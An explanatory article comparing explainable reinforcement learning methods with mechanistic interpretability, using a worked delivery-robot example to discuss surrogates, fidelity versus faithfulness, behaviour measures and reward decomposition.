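# Explaining reinforcement learning agents: explainable RL methods compared with mechanistic analysis

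## Trained agents and two ways of explaining them

Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL) is the study of how to make the behaviour of agents trained by reward understandable to people. Such agents play games, steer robots and time traffic lights. Many choose their actions with a deep neural network, and nobody can read the reasons for an action from the network's weights. XRL methods therefore give people something easier to read, such as a picture, a few selected episodes or a small decision tree. In mechanistic analysis, researchers look inside the network for the representations and computations that produce the agent's actions, then change these to see whether the behaviour changes as they expected.

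### States, actions, rewards and values

At each step, an agent is in some *state* (the relevant facts about its situation), takes an *action*, receives a number called the *reward*, and enters a new state. This set-up is called a Markov decision process. It consists of the possible states, the possible actions, a function that determines the reward, and a function that determines the probability of each next state. The agent is not given these functions in advance and has to learn by trial and error. Often it receives only partial information about the state, called an *observation*, such as a camera image.

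The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, at most 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 1$ the return is a plain sum.

A *policy* is the rule that maps what the agent observes to an action, or to a probability for each action. The *Q-value* $Q(s,a)$ is the agent's expected return if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy from then on. Training aims to find the policy with the highest expected return. An agent with accurate Q-values for that policy can act well by taking the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

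### An invented delivery robot

The robot in this example is hypothetical, and the numbers are small enough to check by hand. It gets +10 for a delivery, −20 for damage, and −1 for every step. Damage ends the run, and rewards are not discounted.

At a fork in a corridor the robot can go the short way or the long way. The short way takes two steps, and on the second step the robot spills its load with probability $p$. A spill counts as damage. If all goes well the return is 10 − 2 = 8, and after a spill it is −20 − 2 = −22, so

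$$Q(\text{fork, short}) = 8(1-p) - 22p = 8 - 30p.$$

The long way takes six safe steps and is worth 10 − 6 = 4. The short way is therefore better when $p$ is below 2/15, or about 13%.

Whether it does depends on the floor, because $p$ is 0.1 when the floor is dry and 0.5 when it is wet. Throughout training, a warning sign stands at the fork whenever the floor is wet, and only then.

One other place that matters is beside an open stairwell, two safe steps from the robot's destination. Going forward from there is worth 8, but turning is worth −1 − 20 = −21 because the robot falls at once.

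| State | First action | Second action |
|---|---|---|
| Fork, no sign ($p$ = 0.1) | short way: 5 | long way: 4 |
| Fork, warning sign ($p$ = 0.5) | short way: −7 | long way: 4 |
| Beside the stairwell | forward: 8 | turn: −21 |

The robot's camera shows both the sign and the floor, but its network uses only the sign, so wetness alone does not affect what the robot does. We can stipulate this because the example is invented, but a good explanation of a real agent would have to reveal it, since nobody knows it beforehand.

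### How a network comes to hold a policy

Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, gives the update rule of Q-learning, a standard way of learning these values from experience. The agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$, lands in state $s'$, and corrects its old estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\bigr)$$

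The term in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and one based on slightly more information, which combines the reward just received with the best value available from the next state. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much the update reduces this difference.

On a dry floor, after the robot takes the first step of the short way, it has one step left. That step yields 9 with probability 0.9 and −21 with probability 0.1, which averages 6. If the robot has already learned this average but its estimate for choosing the short way at the fork is still 0, then with $\alpha = 0.5$ the first update gives 0 + 0.5 × (−1 + 6 − 0) = 2.5. The next gives 3.75, and with further updates the estimate approaches 5. The estimate the robot uses to choose at the fork now includes the risk of a spill on the second step.

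A table of Q-values works for a handful of states but not for camera images, because the robot will hardly ever see the same image twice. Deep Q-Network (DQN), an algorithm from 2015, replaces the table with a neural network that takes in the observation and outputs a Q-value for each action. Each update adjusts the network's weights slightly to move the output towards the target. Other algorithms, such as A3C, train a policy and a value function together. In both cases the policy is spread over the weights, and no single place in the network holds a rule like "take the long way when the floor is wet".

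The update rule also contains no information about why an action is good. In the robot's training, the sign and the wet floor predict the same −7. A network can learn the right Q-values by using the sign, the floor or both, and no reward the robot receives distinguishes between these networks. Which one training produces depends on other factors, plausibly including how easy each cue is to detect in the image. An agent that relies on a cue that merely accompanied the right one has learned a *shortcut*.

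### Explainable reinforcement learning

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) traces the recent interest in XRL to an explainable AI project at DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. The project began with supervised learning, where a model predicts a label from data, and later expanded to other tasks, including agents. Many XRL techniques still reflect that origin, since they are methods for explaining classifiers, with the state as the input and the action as the label.

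Saulières reviews more than 250 papers and finds no agreed way of classifying them. The papers differ in what they explain (a single action, a sequence, or a whole policy), but a more basic difference is whether the agent was readable to begin with.

*Readable-by-design* methods train a policy that already has a form people can follow, such as a decision tree, a set of if-then rules, an equation or a short program. Saulières counts 54 works of this kind. For the robot, such a policy might be a single rule that takes the long way if there is a sign and the short way otherwise. The policy is its own explanation, so there is no separate explanation to check against the agent. Rudin (2018) makes the best-known case for this approach in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, arguing that on structured data with meaningful features, simple models are usually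 about as accurate as deep networks, so a black box has little advantage. She grants that deep learning has major performance gains in computer vision, which weakens the argument for agents that act on images. Even a policy in a readable form can be hard to interpret if it is too long, as Saulières reports of one written entirely as logical clauses.

*Post-hoc* methods explain an agent after training, when it wasn't built to be readable. A common method is to train a *surrogate*, a simpler model that imitates the agent. The researcher runs the agent, records its states and actions, and fits a model, such as a decision tree, that predicts the action from the state. Saulières finds 34 works on surrogates, half of which use decision trees. The idea is older than XRL. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, lists works from as early as 1995 that compare a surrogate's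 outputs with the original's. Milani and colleagues caution that people read only the approximation, not the original policy, and that the surrogate may be wrong in new states because it has learned only from those in the recorded runs.

Another common post-hoc method produces a *saliency map*, a picture of which parts of the input most affect the agent's output. In one version described by Milani and colleagues, the researcher blurs one patch of the image at a time and measures how much the policy changes. This could well work better than a surrogate for the robot, since blurring the sign changes its choice and blurring the puddle does not. But the map would show only that the sign matters, so a robot that headed for warning signs could produce the same map as one that avoided them. Rudin makes this point with an image classifier whose maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look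 essentially the same.

### Mechanistic analysis

People were looking inside networks long before the field had its present name. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) starts its history with work from the 1960s on what particular architectures can compute. By 1991, Jeffrey Elman was tracking the internal states of a small recurrent network (one with a memory) as it processed a sentence word by word. Later that decade, other researchers extracted finite-state machines from such networks. A closely related XRL method turns an agent's recurrent network into a state machine.

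According to Saphra and Wiegreffe's *Mechanistic?* (2024), Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" for the Circuits thread, a series of articles by OpenAI researchers that began in 2020. He wanted to distinguish the analysis of circuits (groups of connected components inside a network) from saliency methods, which were facing growing scepticism. An early definition compares the work to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. People now use the term for almost any inspection of a network's internals, and sometimes for whatever a particular community of researchers publishes.

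Barez and colleagues define mechanistic analysis more strictly. The analysis must examine the network's internals rather than only its inputs and outputs, and it must support causal claims by intervening on those internals. Even an analysis that meets both conditions may show only that some internal change alters the behaviour, which is a much weaker result than identifying the mechanism.

As for how the work goes, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide reverse engineering into three steps: break the network into parts, form hypotheses about what each part does and how the parts interact, and test the hypotheses. If the tests fail, the researcher goes back and revises the parts or the hypotheses. For the robot, someone might find a pattern of internal activity that appears whenever a sign is in view and guess that it drives the choice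 at the fork. If that is right, suppressing the pattern while the sign is still standing there should send the robot down the short way. (Reading a concept out of the activations is not enough, because in the training data anything that tracks the sign also tracks the wet floor perfectly.)

Sharkey and colleagues divide interpretability research into three threads that arose roughly one after another. In the first, researchers build models that are readable by design. In the second, which grew with large networks, they try to explain why a model made a particular decision. In the third, mechanistic work, they try to explain how the network solves a whole class of problems. The first two correspond closely to readable-by-design and post-hoc XRL, so XRL and mechanistic analysis differ largely in what researchers are trying to explain, not only in their tools.

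The mechanistic question deserves separate attention because a network's solution may not resemble anything a person would write down. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small network that had learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces). The network used a method based on Fourier transforms rather than adding and carrying as a person would, and researchers understood the method only after analyzing the network's internals. A decision tree fitted to the network's answers would not have revealed it.

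A surrogate needs only a record of states and actions, whereas mechanistic analysis needs access to the network's activations and the ability to change them, which outsiders often lack. The survey by Barez and colleagues concentrates on transformers, the architecture behind current language models, and lists transfer to other architectures as an open problem. This matters for XRL because many agents use convolutional or recurrent networks.

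### Fidelity and faithfulness

Suppose someone fits a decision tree to the robot's behaviour at the fork, and the tree predicts that the robot will go the long way if the floor is wet and the short way if it is dry. There are two answers to how good an explanation this is, and the literature does not distinguish them clearly. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) notes that researchers use both "fidelity" and "faithfulness" for how well an explanation captures the model's underlying behaviour, and *Unifying VXAI* classifies the comparison of a surrogate's outputs with the original's as "output faithfulness".

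*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes fidelity from faithfulness, and its usage is helpful here. *Fidelity* is the degree to which an explanation that is itself a model reproduces the original model's decisions. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that actually led to the decision.

Fidelity has a simple formula. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, define it for a black box $B$ and an explanation $E$ as

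$$\text{fidelity}(E) = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\bigl[\ell(E(x), B(x))\bigr],$$

where $p$ is a distribution over inputs and $\ell$ is a measure of disagreement. If $\ell$ is 1 when the two outputs differ and 0 when they match, fidelity is just the share of inputs on which they agree. A fidelity figure therefore means little until one knows which inputs went into it.

On the robot's training states the tree has a fidelity of 100%. It is also unfaithful, since it names the floor and the network reads the sign. The error becomes visible only when sign and water come apart:

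- A cleaner leaves the sign out after the floor has dried. The tree predicts the short way, worth 5. The robot takes the long way, worth 4, and loses a point.
- A pipe leaks and nobody has put up a sign. The tree predicts the long way, worth 4. The robot takes the short way, worth −7, and is 11 points worse off on average.

Anyone who trusted the tree would have expected the robot to cope with the leak.

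Lakkaraju and Bastani prove more generally that when features are correlated, an explanation can have perfect fidelity and still rest on entirely different features from the black box. They also built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender, and generated an explanation that replaced both with features users would like to see, such as earlier time in jail. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust the model when they saw that explanation than when they saw the model's actual rules. The researchers designed the explanation to mislead, so the study gives little evidence of how often a surrogate built in good faith misleads by accident. The robot's tree was misleading without anyone intending it, because two cues were never separated in the training set.

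Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. Their model depended on race, and they concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin objects that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model could match the scores by using race even if COMPAS depends on race only through those correlations. COMPAS is proprietary, so outsiders can't easily settle the question.

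Many evaluations treat fidelity as evidence of faithfulness because they implicitly assume, as Jacovi and Goldberg note, that two models give the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. This is false for the tree and the network on the training states. One remedy is to measure fidelity on more varied states. If one fork in ten has a sign without water or water without a sign, the tree's fidelity drops to 90%, and the disagreements reveal that the tree and the network rely on different cues. This works well when someone already suspects which cues to separate. It cannot work in every case because, as Barez and colleagues point out, two models with identical input–output behaviour can compute their outputs in radically different ways. The state machines that XRL researchers extract from recurrent agents show the same gap between behaviour and computation. Milani and colleagues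 observe that the agent acts *as if* it were following the machine, but internally it does something else.

An explanation can also be convincing to people, which Jacovi and Goldberg call *plausibility*, without being true. "It went the long way because the floor was wet" sounds more sensible than "because there was a sign", so a person asked to judge the two would probably prefer the false one. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness. They also treat the readability of readable-by-design models as a claim that needs checking. Attention weights in language networks, for example, were once considered inherently interpretable, until later studies cast doubt on whether they reflected the model's reasoning.

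Jacovi and Goldberg think complete faithfulness is unattainable because any explanation shorter than the model leaves something out. They prefer to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given task or range of inputs. The explanation "The robot took the long way because of the sign" does not describe how the network finds a sign among the pixels, but it lets us correctly predict what the robot will do when a pipe leaks.

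## Deciding what the explanation must answer

The explanation "because of the sign" tells a developer which cue the delivery robot's network uses. It doesn't tell a manager whether the robot would still take the long way if the penalty for damage were smaller, and it doesn't tell anyone how the network came to rely on the sign. The first step in explaining an agent is therefore to decide which question to answer. Milani and colleagues ask researchers to state clearly which questions their technique can address, because users could ask almost anything.

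### Five explanation targets

*BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) combines the categories of three earlier surveys into five *explanation targets*, the things an explanation can be about. The paper counts below come from *BXRL*, and the example questions are about the robot.

| Target | Example question | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Why did the robot take the long way just now? | 105 |
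| Trajectory | Which steps of this morning's run led to the spill? | 11 |
| Policy | How does the robot decide in general? | 192 |
| Objective | What is the robot trying to achieve? | 3 |
| Learning | How did the robot come to rely on the sign? | 17 |

Actions and policies account for 297 of the 328 entries, or about 91%. Saulières's own count is similar, with 176 works on policies, 90 on actions and 13 on sequences. He suspects this pattern also comes from work on classifiers, where an explanation usually covers either one decision or the whole model. A classifier has no episodes, so the inherited methods are little help to someone who wants to know which early step caused a crash much later.

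The counts probably exaggerate the imbalance, though. All three surveys have categories for actions and policies, but sequences, objectives and learning each have a category in only one survey, so each of the small counts comes from a single survey. Rachum and colleagues also list a method that splits the reward into named parts under actions, although its output describes the agent's objectives. Explanation was not the main aim of about 30 of the works that Saulières lists under policies. Some of these are hierarchical methods whose developers mainly wanted better performance.

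Researchers don't agree on how to categorize methods, which adds to the uncertainty. In *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022) object that Milani and colleagues' categories overlap, since a policy written as a program fits two of them. They sort methods by which part they explain, whether the agent's model, the reward, the state or the task. Still, Saulières had a category for sequences and found only 13 works to put in it, so that gap looks real.

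None of these numbers measure what users want to know. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) cites a 2009 study by Lim, Dey and Avrahami, which found that people most often want answers to "why" and "why not" questions.

### Why this rather than that

"Why" and "why not" questions are closely related, because someone who asks why P happened usually wants to know why P happened rather than Q. Philosophers call P the *fact* and Q the *foil*, and an explanation that compares them is *contrastive*. Rachum and colleagues give the example of a barn fire. "There was oxygen in the barn" is true but useless as an explanation, because the neighbouring buildings also had oxygen and did not burn. The philosopher Peter Lipton's rule is to cite a cause that is present in the history of the fact and absent from the history of the foil.

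Take the leaking pipe again: there is no sign, and the robot goes the short way over a wet floor. The right explanation depends on the foil:

- *Why the short way rather than the long way?* With no sign in view, the network outputs the values it learned for a dry floor, 5 for the short way and 4 for the long way.
- *Why the short way today, when it took the long way yesterday over an equally wet floor?* There was a sign yesterday.

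Both answers are correct, but the one about yesterday is more useful for preventing the next spill. The floor was wet on both days, so the wet floor cannot explain the difference between them.

People often don't state the foil, the alternative they want the agent's action compared with, so an explanation system has to guess it or let the user supply it. *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim and Riedl, 2022) lets the user supply it. In the paper's example, the user expects the agent to go up, but it goes down. An answer based on the policy alone gives the user little to act on, whereas "it prefers to avoid the stairs" helps them predict what the agent will do next. The method produces such answers by training an additional model for each type of reward alongside the policy, so it requires access to training.

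The foil can also be an entire policy. Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences*, let a user ask why the agent follows its learned policy instead of another, and answer by comparing the two policies' expected consequences. They point out that people also have questions specific to agents, such as how long the agent will take to reach a goal or why it keeps going in a loop.

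One method can serve several targets. *Why? Why not? When?* (Mishra et al., 2021) fits a decision tree to the policy and uses it to answer the three questions in its title. These include "Why would you take this action in this state?", which is about an action, and "When would you take this action?", which is about the policy. The answers are only as faithful as the tree, and the tree fitted to the delivery robot would give the wrong reason for both questions.

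With several agents, a question also has to specify which agent it is about. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026) answer "when", "why not" and "what" questions about teams without central control, where the order of events is uncertain. In their user studies, their summaries and answers significantly improved how well people answered questions about the agents.

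### A recurring behaviour as a number

Some questions fit none of the five targets. Rachum and colleagues imagine a music recommender that works well except that it plays "The Final Countdown" for 10% of queries. Playing the song once is fine, so explaining a single action would not address the problem. Explaining the whole policy would mostly cover the other 90% of queries.

They therefore propose *behaviour* as a sixth target. Following the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, they treat a behaviour as a tendency to act in a certain way in certain situations. It recurs across episodes, comes in degrees and is limited in scope. A *behaviour measure* is any function that assigns a number to a policy,

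$$m : \Pi \to \mathbb{R},$$

where $\Pi$ is the set of possible policies and a higher number means that the policy shows the behaviour more strongly. In practice $m$ can be the average probability of some action over a fixed set of observations.

Take the behaviour "goes the short way over a wet floor", and suppose that the robot now picks its route at random, with probabilities that its network outputs. Someone collects four images of a wet fork, two with a sign and two without, and the network gives the short way probabilities of 0.02, 0.04, 0.95 and 0.91. Then

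$$m(\pi) = \frac{0.02 + 0.04 + 0.95 + 0.91}{4} = 0.48.$$

If $m$ were computed from only the two images that show a sign, which are all that training contained, it would be 0.03 and the behaviour would seem almost absent. Like a fidelity figure, $m$ depends heavily on which observations are used to compute it.

A contrastive question can also be restated as a question about a number. Suppose the floor is wet, and the agent takes the short way with probability 0.95 in one image without a sign and 0.02 in one with a sign. "Why does the agent take the short way here and not there?" then becomes "Why is the difference between these probabilities as high as 0.93?"

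The measure depends only on the probabilities of actions, not on whether a spill follows. Researchers can therefore calculate it without running the agent, and can also calculate how a small change in each weight would raise or lower it. Rachum and colleagues describe how to adapt three existing methods to explain a high or low value of $m$:

- *Data attribution* looks for the training records that pushed the weights in a direction that increased $m$. It covers only one round of training at a time, so it misses how a record affects the data the agent collects later.
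- *Shapley values*, a way of dividing credit that comes from game theory, show how much each input feature contributes to $m$. Exact calculation is feasible for about 20 features at most.
- *Counterfactual policies* show the smallest change to the policy that would bring $m$ to a chosen level $m^*$.

The counterfactual policy minimises

$$|m(\pi_\theta) - m^*| + k \cdot D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\theta_0} \,\|\, \pi_\theta),$$

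where $\pi_{\theta_0}$ is the original policy, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the new policy departs from it, and $k$ sets how much that departure counts. By comparing the two policies, a researcher can see in which situations the agent would have to act differently. There may be several equally small changes, and the method may find a different one each time.

Rachum and colleagues implement none of these adaptations, but they do define and track one behaviour in a driving simulator, where an agent earns up to 0.4 per step for speed and loses 1 for a collision. They picked six observations in which the agent changed lanes or accelerated and crashed two steps later, and averaged the probabilities of those actions. During training the agent first learned to slow down and keep right, and its survival rate rose from 0.04 to 0.85. After about four million steps it began to drive faster and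 crash more often, because the reward for extra speed outweighed the collision penalties. The researchers could infer this from the rewards, so the example shows that they can measure a behaviour, but not yet that measuring it leads to better explanations.

More complicated behaviours are also harder to define. If a measure of overtaking uses an image with the next car 20 metres ahead, a policy that waits until the gap is 10 metres will score too low. Overtaking also takes several actions at different times. And a policy may act arbitrarily in situations it never reaches, so its score on images of those situations is meaningless.

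A behaviour measure could define precisely what a mechanistic analysis is studying. For instance, a researcher who suppressed the robot's internal pattern for "sign" could test the prediction that $m$ on the signed images rises from 0.03 towards 0.9. Rachum and colleagues suggest that a behaviour measure would give a common form to work already under way on language models, such as work on how often they refuse requests.

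### Matching the question to a method

A method can be used only if the person asking has the access it needs. For instance, simulating what would happen after a different action requires a simulator or a learned model of the environment.

| Question | Method | What it needs | Main audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which goals favoured this action over that one? | Splitting the reward into named parts | Reward function; Q-values for each part | Developer, operator |
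| Which parts of the input mattered? | Saliency map or feature attribution | Policy outputs on altered inputs, or weights | Developer |
| What change in the state would change the action? | Counterfactual state | Recorded states and actions; often a trained image generator | Operator, layperson |
| What would have happened after another action? | Simulated alternative | Policy; simulator or learned model of the environment | Operator |
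| What does this action bring about, and to what end? | Causal model | Causal graph, drawn by hand or learned; interaction data | Operator, layperson |
| How does the agent act when it matters most? | Selected examples | Runs of the agent; often Q-values | Layperson, operator |
| What rule does the agent roughly follow? | Surrogate tree or program | Recorded states and actions; readable features | Developer |
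| How strongly does the agent show this habit, and why? | Behaviour measure | Action probabilities; for the reasons, often weights or training records | Developer |
| Which experiences taught it this? | Data attribution | Training records; weights during training | Developer |
| What computation in the network produces this? | Mechanistic analysis | Weights and activations, and the ability to change them | Developer, researcher |

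The audience column is a judgement about who could use each answer. Few researchers have checked whether these audiences can use the answers. Saulières finds user studies in only 55 of 238 XRL papers.

### Letting a language model choose

An operator who has never heard of XRL would struggle to pick the right row. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to make this choice. The agent it explains controls two pumps that feed four connected water tanks and tries to keep the lower two at set levels. A user types a question, and one language model chooses a method and fills in details such as the time interval. Another turns the resulting charts into a short written answer. Three more write, check and repair code when a question requires it.

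The system can show which state variables influenced an action, and which rewards the agent expects and when. It can also simulate a different action, style (such as "more conservative") or controller. These explanations require the policy network, a simulator and the reward function's code. The system doesn't cover questions about the policy as a whole.

To test how well language models choose a method, Kim and colleagues wrote 90 questions and ran the set ten times. GPT-4.1 chose the intended method for 97.5% of the questions when its instructions included a few labelled examples and 96.6% when they only described the methods, or two to three mistakes per run. The smallest model tested, GPT-4.1-nano, scored 88.7% and 85.0%. Most mistakes involved requests for a different style of control, such as "keep the same action", which another method could also have handled, so some would have done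 users little harm. GPT-4.1 also filled in the details correctly every time. Newer models would probably choose more accurately, but every test question had a suitable method, and real users will ask some questions that don't.

Writing a new controller was harder. Some generated code crashed, and some ran but did the wrong thing, such as failing to keep a pump at its maximum whenever the level was low. Kim and colleagues allowed up to ten attempts per request. In their tests, the model that suggests repairs greatly reduced both attempts and failures. Without it, the system often repeated the same error.

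Kim and colleagues tested the system on this one set of tanks and ran no user study, so the accuracy figures measure how well it chooses a method, not whether its answers are true or useful. In one of their examples, the level in the first tank briefly moves the wrong way when the target levels change, and a user asks whether doing the opposite of what the agent did would prevent this. They report that in the simulation the opposite action reduced the wrong-way movement in the first tank, but made it worse in the second and led to poorer control overall. The system chose the right method for this question, but a sample answer in the supplementary material leaves out the improvement and wrongly claims that the opposite action amplifies the movement.

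## Splitting the reward into named parts

At the fork with no sign in view, the delivery robot's Q-values are 5 for the short way and 4 for the long way. These numbers determine which way it goes but don't show why, because each one combines the chance of a delivery, the risk of a spill and the time the route takes. In *reward decomposition*, a designer divides the reward into named types, and the agent learns a separate Q-value for each type.

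### One Q-function for each type

The designer first picks a set of reward types that add up to the original reward at every step:

$$R(s,a) = \sum_c R_c(s,a)$$

For the robot, the types are delivery (+10), damage (−20) and time (−1 per step). The agent then learns one Q-function $Q_c$ per type. In a deep network these are usually separate output layers, or *heads*, on top of shared layers. To act, the agent adds up the heads and takes the action with the highest total:

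$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

The parts add up to the ordinary Q-value because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. This only works if every part predicts rewards under the same policy, the one the agent actually follows.

Suppose the robot is one step before the fork, with no sign in view. It will take the short way when it gets there, so the fork is worth 9 for delivery, −2 for damage and −2 for time, or 5 in total. If we instead calculate each Q-function for the route that is best for its own type of reward, the delivery value becomes 10 and the damage value 0, both from the long way, while the time value stays at −2, from the short way. The total is then 8, which is more than any route is worth. If the robot could also enter a side passage with a single safe route of four steps, worth 10 − 4 = 6, it would choose the fork because it values the fork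 at 8, even though it would get only 5 there.

The correct update for each type is

$$Q_c(s,a) \leftarrow Q_c(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl(r_c + \gamma\,Q_c(s',a^+) - Q_c(s,a)\bigr), \qquad a^+ = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_k Q_k(s',a').$$

All types use the same next action $a^+$, the best one overall. The only difference in the faulty version is that each type uses the action that maximizes its own $Q_c$.

### From agent design to explanation

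Splitting the reward into parts began as a way to build agents. In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Russell and Zimdars (2003) built an agent from subagents, each with its own reward function, and a central arbitrator that chose the action with the highest summed Q-value. Some subagents could then ignore much of the state. Russell and Zimdars already recognized that the agent as a whole behaves suboptimally if every subagent runs ordinary Q-learning on its own reward. They solved this by using Sarsa, which learns from the action the agent actually takes next.

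van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, wanted faster learning and knowingly accepted the faulty update. Each part of the reward typically depends on only a few features, so its Q-function is easier to learn, and they were content with a policy that was good but not optimal. In the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man their agent, HRA, scored 25,304 points, against 15,693 for a human player and 6,673 for the best earlier method. HRA also had a lot of help, including the extracted positions of all the objects and close to 1,800 separate value functions, so the split alone does not account for the score.

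In a simpler fruit-collecting task, one version of HRA evaluated every part under a policy that moves at random. These values add up exactly because the policy is the same for every part, and HRA learned better with them than with the faulty values.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) made explanation the main purpose of splitting the reward, although members of the same group had already tried the idea in *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*. Juozapaitis and colleagues took the shared-action update from an algorithm for teams of agents. They proved that, with a table of Q-values and the usual conditions for Q-learning, the Q-values for each part converge to their correct values under the optimal policy, but the proof does not cover neural networks.

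They rejected Sarsa for explanations because the values it learns include the effects of exploration. Suppose that during training the robot turns at random one time in 20 when it is beside the stairwell. Sarsa would learn a damage value of about −1 there, and the explanation would include a risk that disappears once the robot stops exploring.

### Comparing two actions

A *reward difference explanation* (RDX) subtracts one action's parts from the other's, $\Delta_c = Q_c(s,a_1) - Q_c(s,a_2)$, and usually takes the form of a bar chart. At the fork without a sign, it looks like this:

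| Reward type | Short way | Long way | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 9 | 10 | −1 |
| Damage | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Time | −2 | −6 | +4 |
| Total | 5 | 4 | +1 |

The robot takes the short way because the time it saves outweighs a slightly higher chance of a spill.

Three bars are easy to read, but the reward for an agent that played the video game Dota 2 had more than ten types. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a *minimal sufficient explanation* (MSX), which keeps only the most important reasons. Let $d$ be the total size of the negative differences. The positive half of the explanation is the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all of them:

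$$\text{MSX}^+ = \arg\min_{M} |M| \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_{c \in M} \Delta_c > d$$

If several sets are equally small, the method uses the one with the largest sum. At the fork, $d = 1 + 2 = 3$ and time alone contributes 4, so MSX⁺ is {time}.

The negative half, MSX⁻, justifies including every reason in MSX⁺. It is the smallest set of disadvantages whose total size exceeds $v$, the sum of MSX⁺ without its smallest advantage. If another agent's differences are +5, +4, +1, −6 and −1, then $d$ is 7 and MSX⁺ consists of +5 and +4. Without the +4, $v$ is 5, which the −6 alone exceeds, so MSX⁻ contains just the −6. For the robot, $v$ is 0, and either disadvantage alone exceeds it. The larger one is chosen, so the full explanation is "time, despite damage".

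An MSX can mislead someone who reads "sufficient" as "necessary". When there is a sign at the fork, the long way beats the short way by 5 on delivery and 10 on damage, and loses by 4 on time. MSX⁺ is {damage}. The robot would take the long way even with no penalty for damage, because a spill also prevents the delivery. The short way would then be worth 5 − 2 = 3 and the long way 4. A manager who saw only {damage} might wrongly conclude that a small enough penalty would make the robot take the short way. The delivery advantage was also sufficient by itself, but the MSX left it out because the damage advantage was larger.

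The manager can get an answer from the full set of parts. The calculation is exact here because the robot makes no more choices after the fork. In most tasks, a different penalty would also change the agent's later actions, so it would have to relearn its Q-functions.

### What the parts revealed in two simulations

Juozapaitis and colleagues tested three update rules in a small grid world with gold, treasure, a monster and cliffs, where they could calculate the correct values. The networks that used the shared action or Sarsa learned the best policy, and their parts ended up close to the correct values. The HRA agent didn't learn the best policy or the correct values. In the cell directly below the treasure, it kept walking into a wall until the episode ended.

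The parts explained this, which the totals alone would not have done. HRA's treasure values were much the same for every action, while its gold values were higher for the three actions that did not end the episode. The gold values were based on the agent later fetching gold from among the cliffs, and the treasure values on it coming back for the treasure. As at the robot's fork, the sum combined rewards from incompatible plans.

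In Lunar Lander, a simulated rocket landing, the reward includes 100 points for landing safely, −100 for a crash, penalties for using fuel, and several *shaping rewards*, which designers add to guide learning. Near the landing pad, the MSX for firing the main engine contained only the shaping rewards for speed and for distance from the pad, and the crash penalty contributed little to the comparison between actions. Juozapaitis and colleagues conclude that the shaping rewards dominate the policy, which would be useful for a developer to know. But an RDX shows only differences between actions, so if the agent expects to land safely whichever action it takes now, the crash bar will be close to zero however large the penalty is.

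The clearest discovery was a bug that made HRA predict huge positive values for types of reward that can only be negative, such as the speed penalty. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced this to the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the network's weights. It produced small positive values early in training, which grew as the network learned from its own predictions. An ordinary Q-value combines all types of reward into one number, so the error would have been harder to see.

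These cases show that the parts are useful to developers. Studies with other users, including *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, also found benefits.

### Splitting the reward by time

A Q-value also hides when the agent expects its rewards. One can recover this by writing it as a sum over future steps:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{h=0}^{\infty} \gamma^h\, \mathbb{E}\bigl[r_h \mid s, a, \pi\bigr]$$

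On a dry floor, the robot receives rewards of −1 and then 6 on the short route, and −1 five times and then 9 on the long route.

In *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2024) train a network to predict, for each action, a list of the next $N$ rewards plus the total of all later rewards. They train the first entry on the reward the agent receives. They train each later entry on the entry before it in the next state's list, since a reward two steps away now will be one step away after the next action. They found that training only the total of the list did not work, presumably because many different lists have the same total.

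The new agents learned to imitate DQN agents that could already play Atari games, first from recorded play and then in the games themselves. In one set of runs, the new agents scored 399 in Breakout, 1,444 in Space Invaders and 2,756 in Ms. Pac-Man, against 387, 1,324 and 2,433 for the originals. These scores come from a single random seed, so they are better evidence that the new agents lost little performance than that they improved. Training ran about 10% slower.

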